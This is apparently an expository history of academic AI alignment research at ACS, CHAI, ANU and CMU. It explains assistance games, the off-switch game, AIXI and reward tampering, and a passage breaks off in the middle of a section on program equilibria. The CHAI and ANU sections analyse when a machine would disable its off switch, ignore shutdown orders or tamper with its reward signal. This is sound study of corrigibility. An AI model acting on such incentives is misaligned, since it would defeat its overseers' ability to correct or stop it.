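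A nonprofit supports the same people in parallel, which lets the group pay competitive salaries and spend money more flexibly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, makes grants to the group through a Czech charity called Epistea. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of ACS* records $58,000 in 2023, and its *General support of Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group* records $706,000 in 2025, including $306,000 in matching money. These two grants don't show the whole budget, but they show that a donor can support the group without sending every payment through a university office.

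In October 2025, *ACS is hiring* (Kulveit, 2025) advertised contracts of one or two years in Prague, London or the San Francisco Bay Area, at $80,000 to $300,000. FHI's contracts were about the same length, but its salaries had to fit Oxford's pay scales. The Prague arrangement removes much of the administrative friction but leaves researchers just as dependent on the next grant.

The group has kept working on theories of agency. In the interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (Filan, 2024), Kulveit discusses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent reduces the gap between what it predicts and what it observes, either by changing its beliefs or by acting on the world. The theory therefore treats perception and action as parts of one process. He also discusses hierarchical agency, which concerns agents made up of other agents. A company, for instance, can pursue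 a goal that none of its employees has, and a satisfactory theory would have to describe the company, the employees and how they influence one another.

Its most prominent publication, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues (2025), argues that people could lose control without any AI seizing power. Economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces that work, people lose this influence, and voting and consumer choice may weaken as well. The paper appeared at a major machine learning conference, and the Czech government's research register lists it among the country's research results, so a Czech university can point to it as it would to a physics paper.

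This is conceptual alignment research by almost any definition, but less clearly agent foundations. In 2025 the group advertised for people to work on long-term strategy, machine learning and the psychology of language models, including a fellow to work on gradual disempowerment. None of these areas was the theory of agency, which the founders had used to introduce the group.

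## The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley

The professors who started the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016 already had posts in established departments, whereas nearly everyone's job at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute depended on the institute. If CHAI closed, its founder, Stuart Russell, would still be a professor of computer science. He also didn't have to persuade a philosophy faculty to hire engineers, because his own department already employed many.

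### How the centre started

Russell and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook on AI. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* page, more than 1,300 universities have used it, and Russell has chaired Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences. When Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended the founding grant, it knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who seemed more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI.

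The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced the grant on 29 August. It was $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year, roughly twice the one-year grant Open Philanthropy gave MIRI at about the same time. Open Philanthropy wanted to build a field, and hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and choose it as a career, and would establish the subject as part of machine learning.

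Russell's collaborators at Berkeley were Pieter Abbeel, who works on robot learning; Anca Dragan, who works on how robots and people interact; and the psychologist Tom Griffiths. Four more computer scientists joined from Cornell and the University of Michigan. Russell had other funding, including about $280,000 from the American military research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. But he had already committed most of it, and he would not have announced a centre without substantial new money. So the centre, unlike its professors, depended on soft money from the start.

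Open Philanthropy remained a major funder, adding $200,000 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in 2019 (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*, 2019) and a five-year renewal of $11,955,246 in January 2021 (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, 2021). The three grants total about $17.7 million. Counted from its award date, the renewal ran out in January 2026, so the centre's current spending must come from newer gifts, other grants or leftover money. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) described the centre as part of the Berkeley AI Research Lab and said that independent donors supported it.

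In September 2026 the centre's staff page listed ten faculty members at four universities, seven research fellows and twenty doctoral students, the newest of whom started in autumn 2025. These numbers are approximate because some entries are years old, including one that lists a psychologist's July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming. ARI, a policy group, still listed Russell as director in July 2026. A nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, employs his assistant, much as a Czech charity supports the researchers in Prague.

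Not everyone at the centre works on alignment. Two of the newer faculty members study inequality, healthcare and public health, and a senior scientist works on how websites recommend news.

### Assistance games

The centre's best-known idea is the assistance game, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced it in a 2016 paper of that name. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was then a doctoral student advised by Dragan, Abbeel and Russell.

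"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" starts from inverse reinforcement learning, an existing technique in which a machine watches someone act and works out what goals would explain the behaviour. The technique has two faults as a method of alignment. The first is that a robot that watches a person make coffee every morning might learn to want coffee for itself, which is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of getting the person what the person wants. The second, harder problem is that watching an expert is often a bad way to learn. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

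An assistance game therefore has two players, a person **H** and a robot **R**, who act together in the same world. Its definition has these parts:

- $S$, the possible states of the world.
- $A^H$ and $A^R$, the actions available to each player.
- $T$, the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
- $\theta$, a fixed description of what the person wants, which only the person can see.
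- $R$, a reward that depends on the state, the two actions and $\theta$.
- $P_0$, the probabilities of the starting state and of each possible $\theta$, which both players know.
- $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Both players try to maximise the same quantity:

$$E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right].$$

The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without anyone having to program these behaviors. In one of the paper's examples, the person can make two items of office supplies, and the robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and each staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ ranges from 0 to 1.

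Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would then conclude that she strongly preferred staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gets only 1, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Giving up 0.02 on her own turn is worthwhile because it avoids misleading the robot. In general, she gets 92(1 − $\theta$) over both turns if she makes two staples, 92$\theta$ if she makes two paperclips, and 51 if she makes one of each. She should therefore make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92. An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only if $\theta$ was exactly one half.

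Planning for two players with different information is usually extremely hard. In this game only $\theta$ is private, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this makes planning much easier. They reduced the game to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of a single decision-maker who can't see everything that matters. The robot can therefore act optimally if it remembers only the current state and its current probabilities for $\theta$. The proof assumes that the person and the robot can agree on a joint strategy in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admitted is not feasible in practice.

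They also ran a simulation in which a robot learned which parts of a grid were valuable. They compared an expert demonstrator that went straight to the best spot and stayed there with one that chose a route to teach the robot more. Over 500 random sets of preferences, the robot learned more from the second demonstrator on every measure. Both demonstrators were algorithms, so the experiment provides no evidence about how well people would teach.

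### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the same idea to shutdown. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much the person would value it. It can act at once, disabling its off switch if necessary; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

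Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The person knows which it is and never makes a mistake. The robot's options are worth:

$$\text{act: } 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2$$

$$\text{switch off: } 0$$

$$\text{let the person decide: } 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

The robot gains 4 by deferring rather than acting, which equals the expected harm the person prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does worse by deferring to a rational person, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

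The robot defers because the person's decision gives it information. If the switch were instead triggered at random half the time, as by lightning, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act. In MIRI's earlier work on correctable agents, the best result researchers could achieve was an agent indifferent to being switched off. The agent in the off-switch game has a positive reason not to disable the switch.

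But people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

$$0.6(1-e) \times 10 - 0.4e \times 10 = 6 - 10e.$$

This is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4, so the robot has a reason to bypass the switch if the person is wrong half the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability that the person lets an action worth *U* go ahead is

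$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where *e* is now the usual mathematical constant and β measures how unreliable the person is. If β is 5, the person misjudges an action worth 10 or −10 about 12 per cent of the time, and one worth 1 or −1 about 45 per cent of the time. When the robot's belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

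Here π′ measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the person's knowledge, and the second is what it would lose if the person overruled it at random.

Making a robot very unsure of everything could strengthen its incentive to defer, but would leave it of little use. In simulations, robots produced the most value when they were exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty reduced this value more when the robots had more actions to choose from, because they also had to work out which one to propose.

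### When the machine knows too much

The incentive to defer shrinks as the machine learns. Let *p* be the machine's probability that the action is good, and return to the simple case in which the person errs with the same probability *e* either way:

$$\text{act: } 10(2p-1) \qquad\qquad \text{defer: } 10(p-e)$$

If the machine expects the action to be good on balance, it defers only when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, meaning that the person is less likely to make a mistake than the machine is to be wrong. A machine that is 99 per cent sure will bypass a person who errs 2 per cent of the time, because acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.7. Even if the person never errs, the machine gains only 0.1 by deferring, so a small delay could be enough to make it act instead.

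MIRI argues that a machine can observe people until it has learned all it can about their preferences, and that it then has no reason to let them correct it. MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference, and it is the basis of a long disagreement with Russell's centre. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed a related weakness in their game, where the robot can learn about the person's preferences only from whether the person uses the switch. With another source of information, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

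Defenders of assistance games reply that a machine is often right not to defer to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not give the child an off switch. If a machine knows better than a person what that person would want, it will make fewer mistakes than the person. On this view, the theory describes what a helpful machine should aim at, and shouldn't have to guarantee that mistaken people can overrule the machine.

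I think the reply works for a machine whose confidence is justified, but people want an off switch mainly in case it isn't. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is sure people want the universe full of paperclips and is uncertain only about the colour. It would take advice on the colour, but it has no doubt about the paperclips themselves, so further observation may only make it more confident in its mistake. The two sides therefore differ mainly on whether designers can write a learning procedure that reliably reaches the right values. If they can't, they need a switch that works even when the procedure has failed.

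### When the machine's model is wrong

With research support from MIRI, Carey (2017) turned this worry into a set of small games in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. A machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half. In one machine in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the machine count the −50 as +54. The machine knows how common each preference is but not that its reward function might be faulty.

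The faulty machine rates the risky action above the safe one whichever preference the person has. Nothing it could learn about the person's preferences would change that ranking, so it ignores an order to shut down. The disaster happens 5 per cent of the time and lowers the person's payoff by 2.5 on average. The person can gain at most 2 from the game, so they lose on average whatever orders they give.

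Carey then tried some repairs:

- **Forced obedience.** If the programmers hard-wire the machine to obey shutdown orders, the person can tell it to take the safe action and then shut down. This earns 1 when the machine works and nothing when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty machine can find a route that avoids the button, it takes that route.
- **A large reward for shutting down.** The faulty machine now shuts down, but so does a working one, and neither does anything useful.
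- **Compensation.** Under a simple version of Stuart Armstrong's method, the machine accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would cost it a little, but avoids the button if doing so brings even a small benefit.

The theorem about rational people doesn't apply to these games because it assumes that the machine correctly infers what the person wants. Carey thought programmers could satisfy that assumption only with extreme precision and foresight. An error elsewhere in the machine can also defeat a check on its reward function. Smitha Milli, later a doctoral student at the centre, and her colleagues had proposed that a machine should first obey every order while testing whether its model predicts those orders, then defer permanently if the model fails. Carey imagined a machine that can't distinguish two actions and always performs the worse one. Its model would appear to predict the person's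 orders perfectly, and the machine would then repeat the bad action forever.

He concluded that a shutdown command should depend on a small piece of code that programmers can rigorously verify, so that it works despite large errors elsewhere. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within an assistance game, so his paper is more a criticism of relying on uncertainty alone than a rejection of the framework.

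The objection seems to have been widely accepted among people sympathetic to the approach. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a broad research agenda, cites Carey for the point that a machine may still resist correction if its designers specify its uncertainty badly. Later work has mostly tried to say exactly when the incentive survives. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent will shut down when it should if it meets four conditions:

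1. It can tell from its observations what the person values.
2. It is able to make itself shut down.
3. The person doesn't ask it to shut down when there is no need.
4. It knows what the person has observed.

These conditions are sufficient, but the first rules out the kind of mistake Carey was worried about. The fourth can fail in ordinary situations, since a machine may not know what its operator has just seen. If instead the machine can see something the person can't, even a perfectly rational person will sometimes press the switch when the action is good, and the machine will treat this as error. Andrew Garber, an intern at the centre around 2024, worked on extending the theory to cases like this.

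*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) replaces the robot's given beliefs with estimates it learns from what the person communicates. The robot again never disables its switch if the person is fully rational, but if the person's rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain about their preferences. This is close to a corollary in the original paper, that a robot certain of the person's preferences defers only to a rational person. The newer paper applies the result to machine learning, where a model that gives a single best guess with no measure of uncertainty could lead a robot to disable the switch. Uncertainty is necessary here but not sufficient, so the result doesn't answer Carey. The paper also covers only a single exchange and leaves repeated exchanges for later work.

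### Why the conferences accepted it

The assistance-game paper appeared at NIPS, one of the most selective machine learning conferences, and the off-switch paper at IJCAI, a major general AI conference. NIPS (2016) published the reviews of the first paper, so readers can compare its reception with MIRI's.

The four referees were not much more impressed by the mathematics than Open Philanthropy's reviewers had been. One called the proofs a bit "hand wavy" and the theoretical results quite straightforward. Another found the results not particularly deep. A third doubted the whole contribution, thought the proof of the POMDP theorem was wrong or unclear, and rejected the proof that expert demonstrations can be a bad way to teach. The fourth wanted an experiment with real data.

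But three of the four liked the model, calling it novel or praising it for bringing several existing problems into one framework. One wrote that the paper's main value depended on how realistic and important the model was. MIRI's reviewers had judged *Inductive Coherence* by the same standard and hadn't seen a reason to care about its definition.

Even a referee with no interest in superintelligence could see that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had contributed to robot learning. They used Markov games and POMDPs, which researchers in the area already understood. They showed that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best response to a particular kind of demonstrator, then proved that the person can sometimes do better by demonstrating differently. In simulation, their approach outperformed an established method. One referee called the discussion of earlier work "very comprehensive",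 whereas MIRI's paper on delayed answers had overlooked relevant literature.

"The Off-Switch Game" is openly about whether an AI would let people turn it off, and its figures show calculations from the model rather than tests of a learning system. It looks very much like conceptual alignment research. Its acceptance suggests that AI conferences will publish such work without an experiment on real systems if the argument uses familiar mathematics and is short enough to check.

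Supervision probably helped too. Hadfield-Menell was a graduate student whose three supervisors had published at these conferences for years, and Open Philanthropy's advisers thought supervision would have helped MIRI. The sample is small, and MIRI did get some papers through peer review, but it would be odd if experienced supervision made no difference.

Mainstream researchers then used the work for their own purposes. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) has a subsection on assistance games as a method for teaching robots. It notes that people may find it easier to demonstrate a task normally than to work out what would teach the robot best. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) stayed closer to the original question, restating the shutdown problem as a standard game in which chance first determines the value of the action.

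The funding was fairly ordinary as well. The funders acknowledged in the two papers include DARPA, the National Science Foundation and an industry-supported centre for self-driving research, alongside donors interested in AI risk. Hadfield-Menell had a National Science Foundation fellowship.

### What the formalism leaves out

An assistance game defines the two players separately from the states of the world. The robot can move things in the world, but it isn't made of anything in it. A real machine runs on hardware that someone could damage, copy or reprogram, and it might be able to change its own code. MIRI's *Embedded Agency* is about agents in this position. A designer can add "disable the switch" to the robot's actions, as the off-switch game does, but nothing that happens in the game can alter how the robot reasons.

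The players also update their probabilities perfectly and know every logical consequence of what they believe, so logical uncertainty never arises. The definition doesn't specify what a robot should do when someone has predicted its behavior by running a copy of its decision procedure, which is the central case for functional decision theory.

The person is idealised too, in that she has fixed preferences and knows what they are. Real people change their minds, and several people may want different things from the same machine. These omissions are easier to repair with the existing mathematics, and researchers at the centre have worked on both. They have used the framework less for the problems about the robot itself.

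The centre does host some agent foundations research. Andrew Critch, a former research fellow at MIRI, is a part-time research scientist there. His interests include logical uncertainty and open-source game theory, the study of programs like FairBot. But he spends most of his time running a company, and no faculty profile on the centre's page lists these topics as a main interest.

### Where the students went

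The centre's staff page lists later jobs for sixteen former doctoral students. Some entries may be out of date, and at least one student left before finishing his degree.

| Destination | Former doctoral students |
|---|---|
| University faculty | Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford), Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton) |
| Companies | Rohin Shah, Michael Dennis and Scott Emmons (Google DeepMind), Olivia Watkins and Sam Toyer (OpenAI), Smitha Milli (Meta), Thanard Kurutach (Cruise), Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) |
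| Nonprofits | Adam Gleave and Vael Gates (FAR AI), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Lawrence Chan (METR), Daniel Filan (MATS) |

Hadfield-Menell is the best evidence that a university will hire someone for this work. He spent his doctorate on machines that are uncertain about their objectives, published the central papers at conferences his field respects, and became an assistant professor at MIT in 2021. Sadigh and Fisac also got faculty posts, but they could have been hired for their robotics alone. Sadigh designs robots that adapt safely to people, and much of Fisac's doctoral work was on avoiding collisions. Fisac also worked on assistance games with Hadfield-Menell and Gates. They modelled a person who deliberately teaches and a robot that interprets the person's actions as teaching, and found that the robot collaborated better as a result.

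All three started their doctorates in 2012 or 2013, several years before the centre opened. None of the eight students listed as starting in 2016 or later has a faculty post. Five went to companies and three to nonprofits. The group is small, and some of them may never have wanted to be professors. Earlier students could not have counted on companies having safety teams, but by the time these eight graduated, companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind had them, so a student who wanted to work on alignment full time no longer needed a university post.

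The centre's postdoctoral researchers have stayed in universities somewhat more often. Karthika Mohan went to Oregon State University and Erdem Bıyık to the University of Southern California, both as assistant professors. Bıyık had been Sadigh's doctoral student at Stanford. Julian Yocum, whom Hadfield-Menell advised at MIT, started a doctorate at the centre in 2024. He works on deep learning theory and on understanding what happens inside trained models, rather than on assistance games.

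## Theories of agents in two computer science groups

Two other computer science groups made idealised agents, like the robot in an assistance game, their main subject. Marcus Hutter's group at the Australian National University (ANU) asked what the best possible agent would do with unlimited computing power. Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University asks how agents should treat one another when they can read each other's code. Students in both groups could work on these questions for an ordinary doctorate in computer science.

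### The AIXI equation

Hutter has worked on his theory, which he calls Universal AI, since 2000. He started at a Swiss institute and later moved to Canberra, according to *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*. The theory describes an agent called AIXI that meets an unknown world in a series of steps. At step $k$ it takes an action $a_k$, then receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, which is just a number. Hutter explains the agent's rule for choosing in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009):

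$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- $q$ is a program that takes in the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards, so each program is one possible world. $U$ is the universal computer that runs it. The sum covers every program that would have printed exactly what the agent has seen so far, followed by one particular future.
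- $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the program's weight, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple worlds count for much more than complicated ones.
- $r_k+\cdots+r_m$ is the total reward from now until the last step, $m$.
- The alternating maxima and sums make up a plan. The agent averages over what it might see next, assumes it will then choose the best action in the light of that, and continues in this way to the end.

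AIXI takes the first action in the best plan, sees what happens, and calculates again.

Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, and it has one lever pull left. In the first program's world, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. In the second program's world, the left lever gives nothing and the right lever gives 5. The first program is 10 bits long and the second is 13, so the first has 2³ = 8 times the weight. The left lever therefore scores 8 × 1 = 8 and the right lever 1 × 5 = 5, and AIXI pulls the left lever. If the right lever gave 10 in the second, less likely world, AIXI would pull it instead.

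The formula leaves little to choose apart from the computer $U$ and the horizon $m$. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter called the model "completely and essentially uniquely defined". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains the limited sense in which the model is optimal. No agent earns a higher expected reward across all computable worlds, weighted by simplicity, but another agent may well do better in any particular world. Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same average into a measure of intelligence, on which AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition.

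No computer can carry out the calculation, because there are infinitely many programs to add up and no general method can identify the ones that run forever without printing the next observation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI is not even limit computable, which would require only a program whose guesses at AIXI's choice eventually settle on the right answer, even if nobody could tell when they had. Hutter also defined a computable version that caps the length and running time of the programs. He describes it in *Research Projects of Marcus Hutter* as optimal but inefficient.

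The equation also places the agent outside its world. Each possible world is a program that takes in actions and returns observations, and nothing inside the program can affect the calculation that chooses the actions. A robot controlled by AIXI could learn that falling rocks crush things, but in none of its possible worlds does a rock crush the robot's computer and stop the calculation. AIXI also gives no weight to a world that contains another AIXI, because each possible world must be a program that a computer can run, and no computer can run AIXI.

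Hutter acknowledged these gaps. In a grant abstract in the Future of Life Institute's *The Control Problem for Universal AI* (2023), he wrote that the theory most needed an account of agents embedded in the real world. As it stood, the agent didn't model itself reliably, had no other agents in its environment, and didn't explore safely, and nobody understood well how to give it goals aligned with human values. Researchers at MIRI had the same concerns.

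### Two doctorates in Canberra

Jan Leike's doctoral work showed that AIXI's optimality guarantees little. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), he and Hutter examined how far AIXI is from being computable. They also showed that a bad prior can make a Bayesian agent of this type keep following almost any policy.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent earns 0.3 a step from its usual routine. Its starting weights give a 99 per cent probability that it will get 0 forever if it ever departs from the routine. Even if it would otherwise get 1 at every step, its expected reward from departing is only 0.01 a step. By its own weights, the agent's optimal choice is therefore never to depart, so it never gets the evidence that would correct its mistake.

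Leike and his co-authors proved that an old method called Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent picks one possible world at random, according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then picks again. In the example, it would eventually act as if the 1 per cent possibility were true and discover that departing from the routine is harmless. Over time, on average, its prospects approach those of an agent that knows which world is real. But the theorem compares the two agents from the learner's current situation. An agent that has permanently ruined its future through an experiment can still satisfy the theorem, because even perfect knowledge wouldn't help it. Such an experiment is one form of the unsafe exploration Hutter worried about.

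The paper won the best student paper award at UAI, an established conference on uncertainty in AI, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*.

Tom Everitt's doctorate was more directly about safety. AIXI maximises the number it receives as its reward, whatever its designers meant that number to measure. If a job earns a reward of 1 when it succeeds, and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, doing the job has an expected reward of 0.8. Tampering with the reward signal so that it always reads 1 has an expected reward of 1, so AIXI chooses to tamper. Everitt studied when agents have reasons to corrupt their rewards or rewrite their own goals, and how a designer might remove those reasons.

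*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) surveys the known safety problems of artificial general intelligence and the research on solving them. It appeared in the survey track of IJCAI, a conference covering all areas of AI, which had also published "The Off-Switch Game". Three years earlier, a doctoral student would have struggled to find enough academic literature for such a survey.

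### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied two agents that play the same game repeatedly, each trying to learn how the other plays. They proved that the agents' play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy, if two conditions hold. Each agent must choose the best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs must contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other agent really follows.

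The second condition is surprisingly hard to meet. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until round *t* or until the other player defects, then defect for good". The best response to any beliefs about these strategies has the same form, so both players have a grain of truth. If the players also consider tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer among the strategies they consider. An agent usually has to be more complicated than anything it can predict. AIXI is an extreme case, since it predicts everything computable but is not itself computable. One of the open problems Hutter listed in 2009 was to find a large class of strategies that contains its own best responses.

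The solution used a device that MIRI researchers had proposed the year before, called a reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary box that answers questions no program could answer alone. A program can ask this one whether a program *T* prints 1 with probability greater than *p*, where *T* may consult the same oracle. The oracle has to obey two rules:

$$\Pr(T \text{ prints } 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{yes} \qquad\qquad \Pr(T \text{ prints } 0) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no}$$

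If neither rule applies, the oracle may answer at random, which prevents a paradox. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether it will itself print 1 with probability greater than one half, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answered yes 70 per cent of the time, the program would print 1 only 30 per cent of the time, and the oracle would have to answer no every time. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes exactly half the time. The program then prints 1 half the time, so neither rule applies.

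Leike and colleagues defined the possible worlds as all the programs that can consult a reflective oracle. They proved that an agent that averages over these worlds and chooses the best action, as AIXI does, is itself a program of this kind. Its possible worlds therefore include some that contain equally powerful agents. They also proved that some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a real program could approximate one, although its user would never know how close the approximation was.

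A grain of truth does not guarantee that agents will approach a Nash equilibrium when they don't know which game they are playing. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and could win them all by never playing tails. With the bad starting weights that Leike and Hutter had described, both players keep playing this way forever because each expects disaster if it changes its play. If all players use Thompson sampling instead, their play becomes ever more likely to be close to a Nash equilibrium, in any computable game with any number of players.

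The paper lists Leike at the Australian National University and Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein at MIRI. The Future of Humanity Institute also claimed the paper in its annual review, because Leike was by then a research associate there. So a nonprofit supplied the central device, and a university student connected it to an open problem and to a conference that would publish the answer. Soares had good reason to expect academics to like this result best. Unlike *Inductive Coherence*, it needed no separate argument that its definition was good, because it solved a problem that game theorists had worked on for two decades.

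It didn't solve everything MIRI wanted. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant call reflective oracles "a very general solution" to the grain of truth problem but add that agents built on them still have major limitations. For example, the agents need unlimited computing power, so they never face logical uncertainty.

### What became of the Canberra group

Hutter's position at ANU depended on more than AIXI. The same research page describes work on methods for finding cancer-related genes, recognising cars in photographs, and standard problems in statistics and learning theory. His four-year project on a universal theory of intelligent learning systems, which ended in 2012, had a purpose that a grant committee with no interest in superintelligence could understand. The university said the project would provide "a gold standard and guidance for researchers working on smart software"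 (Australian National University's *From Universal Induction to Intelligent Systems*).

In 2019 Hutter joined DeepMind, Google's AI company, in London. A 2018 notice on his homepage, marked "postponed", offers doctoral scholarships and a postdoctoral post. He continued to supervise Elliot Catt, who began his doctorate in July 2018 and finished in April 2022 under Hutter and Joel Veness. The Australian Research Council, the country's main public funder for research of this kind, partly funded Catt's thesis, *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, recommended $276,000 for Hutter's work on controlling such agents. The institute's notice is from 2023 but still lists him at ANU, so the award is probably older.

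Hutter kept an honorary professorship, and Meister's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2025), a notice for a Sydney seminar in November 2025, lists both affiliations. An honorary title lets him keep ties with students, but it doesn't give the university a reason to hire someone else in the subject. The university had trained people in the theory of agents for about a decade, and then DeepMind employed Hutter and his two best-known students in AI safety, Leike and Everitt.

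The research continued. ML Anthology's *Hutter, Marcus* lists 87 of Hutter's papers up to 2025, many of them from the main AI and machine learning conferences. He published a new textbook on Universal AI in 2024. According to *Marcus Hutter* in dblp, an index of computer science papers, he and Cole Wyeth published a paper in 2025 at a small conference on general AI, about how a universal AI agent should value outcomes it can't foresee. Theorists no longer need to be in Canberra to work on AIXI, but it was where a student could get a degree for that work.

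### The laboratory at Carnegie Mellon

Conitzer was already a leading researcher in computational game theory when he set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL). Duke University had promoted him straight from assistant to full professor in 2011. Carnegie Mellon University announced that his main appointment would be in its computer science department, where he would lead FOCAL. Like Stuart Russell at Berkeley, he did not need a new centre to keep an academic job.

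The laboratory began on temporary grants from donors with an interest in advanced AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems and people, gave it $500,000 as the foundation's first major grant, and the Center on Emerging Risk Research added $3 million, according to CAIF's *Announcements*. CAIF dates its grant to 2021–2025.

Its doctoral students earn computer science degrees. Caspar Oesterheld was also the laboratory's assistant director while a student, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Caspar Oesterheld*. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* lists Emanuel Tewolde, another of Conitzer's students, as a fellow.

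In a talk, *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), Conitzer said the group was especially interested in "tragedies of algorithmic interaction", in which AI systems that each pursue their own aims leave everyone worse off. He thinks designers can avoid some of these because an AI agent needn't resemble a person. But with such agents, he writes in the Future of Life Institute's *Prof Vincent Conitzer*, researchers' usual intuitions about games, decisions and even beliefs begin to fail.

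### Cooperation by simulation

One result shows that programs can cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma when they can read each other's code. Two people each submit a program to play for them, and each program receives the other's code. Two copies of a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will cooperate. But if someone else writes the same program with one trivial change, the two versions defect against each other.

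A more natural program would simulate the opponent's program and copy its move. But if both players submit this program, neither copy finishes, because each keeps simulating the other. Oesterheld solved this in 2019 by adding randomness. With a small probability *p*, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

When two such programs meet, each simulation either stops or starts another one. Sooner or later a program cooperates without looking. The program that was simulating it copies the move, and so does the one above that, all the way back to the start, so both players always cooperate. The chance that the chain contains exactly *n* runs, counting the original program, and the average length of the chain are

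$$\Pr(n) = (1-p)^{n-1}\,p, \qquad\qquad E[n] = \frac{1}{p}.$$

If *p* is 0.05, the average is 20 runs, and the chain is longer than 100 in about 0.6 per cent of games.

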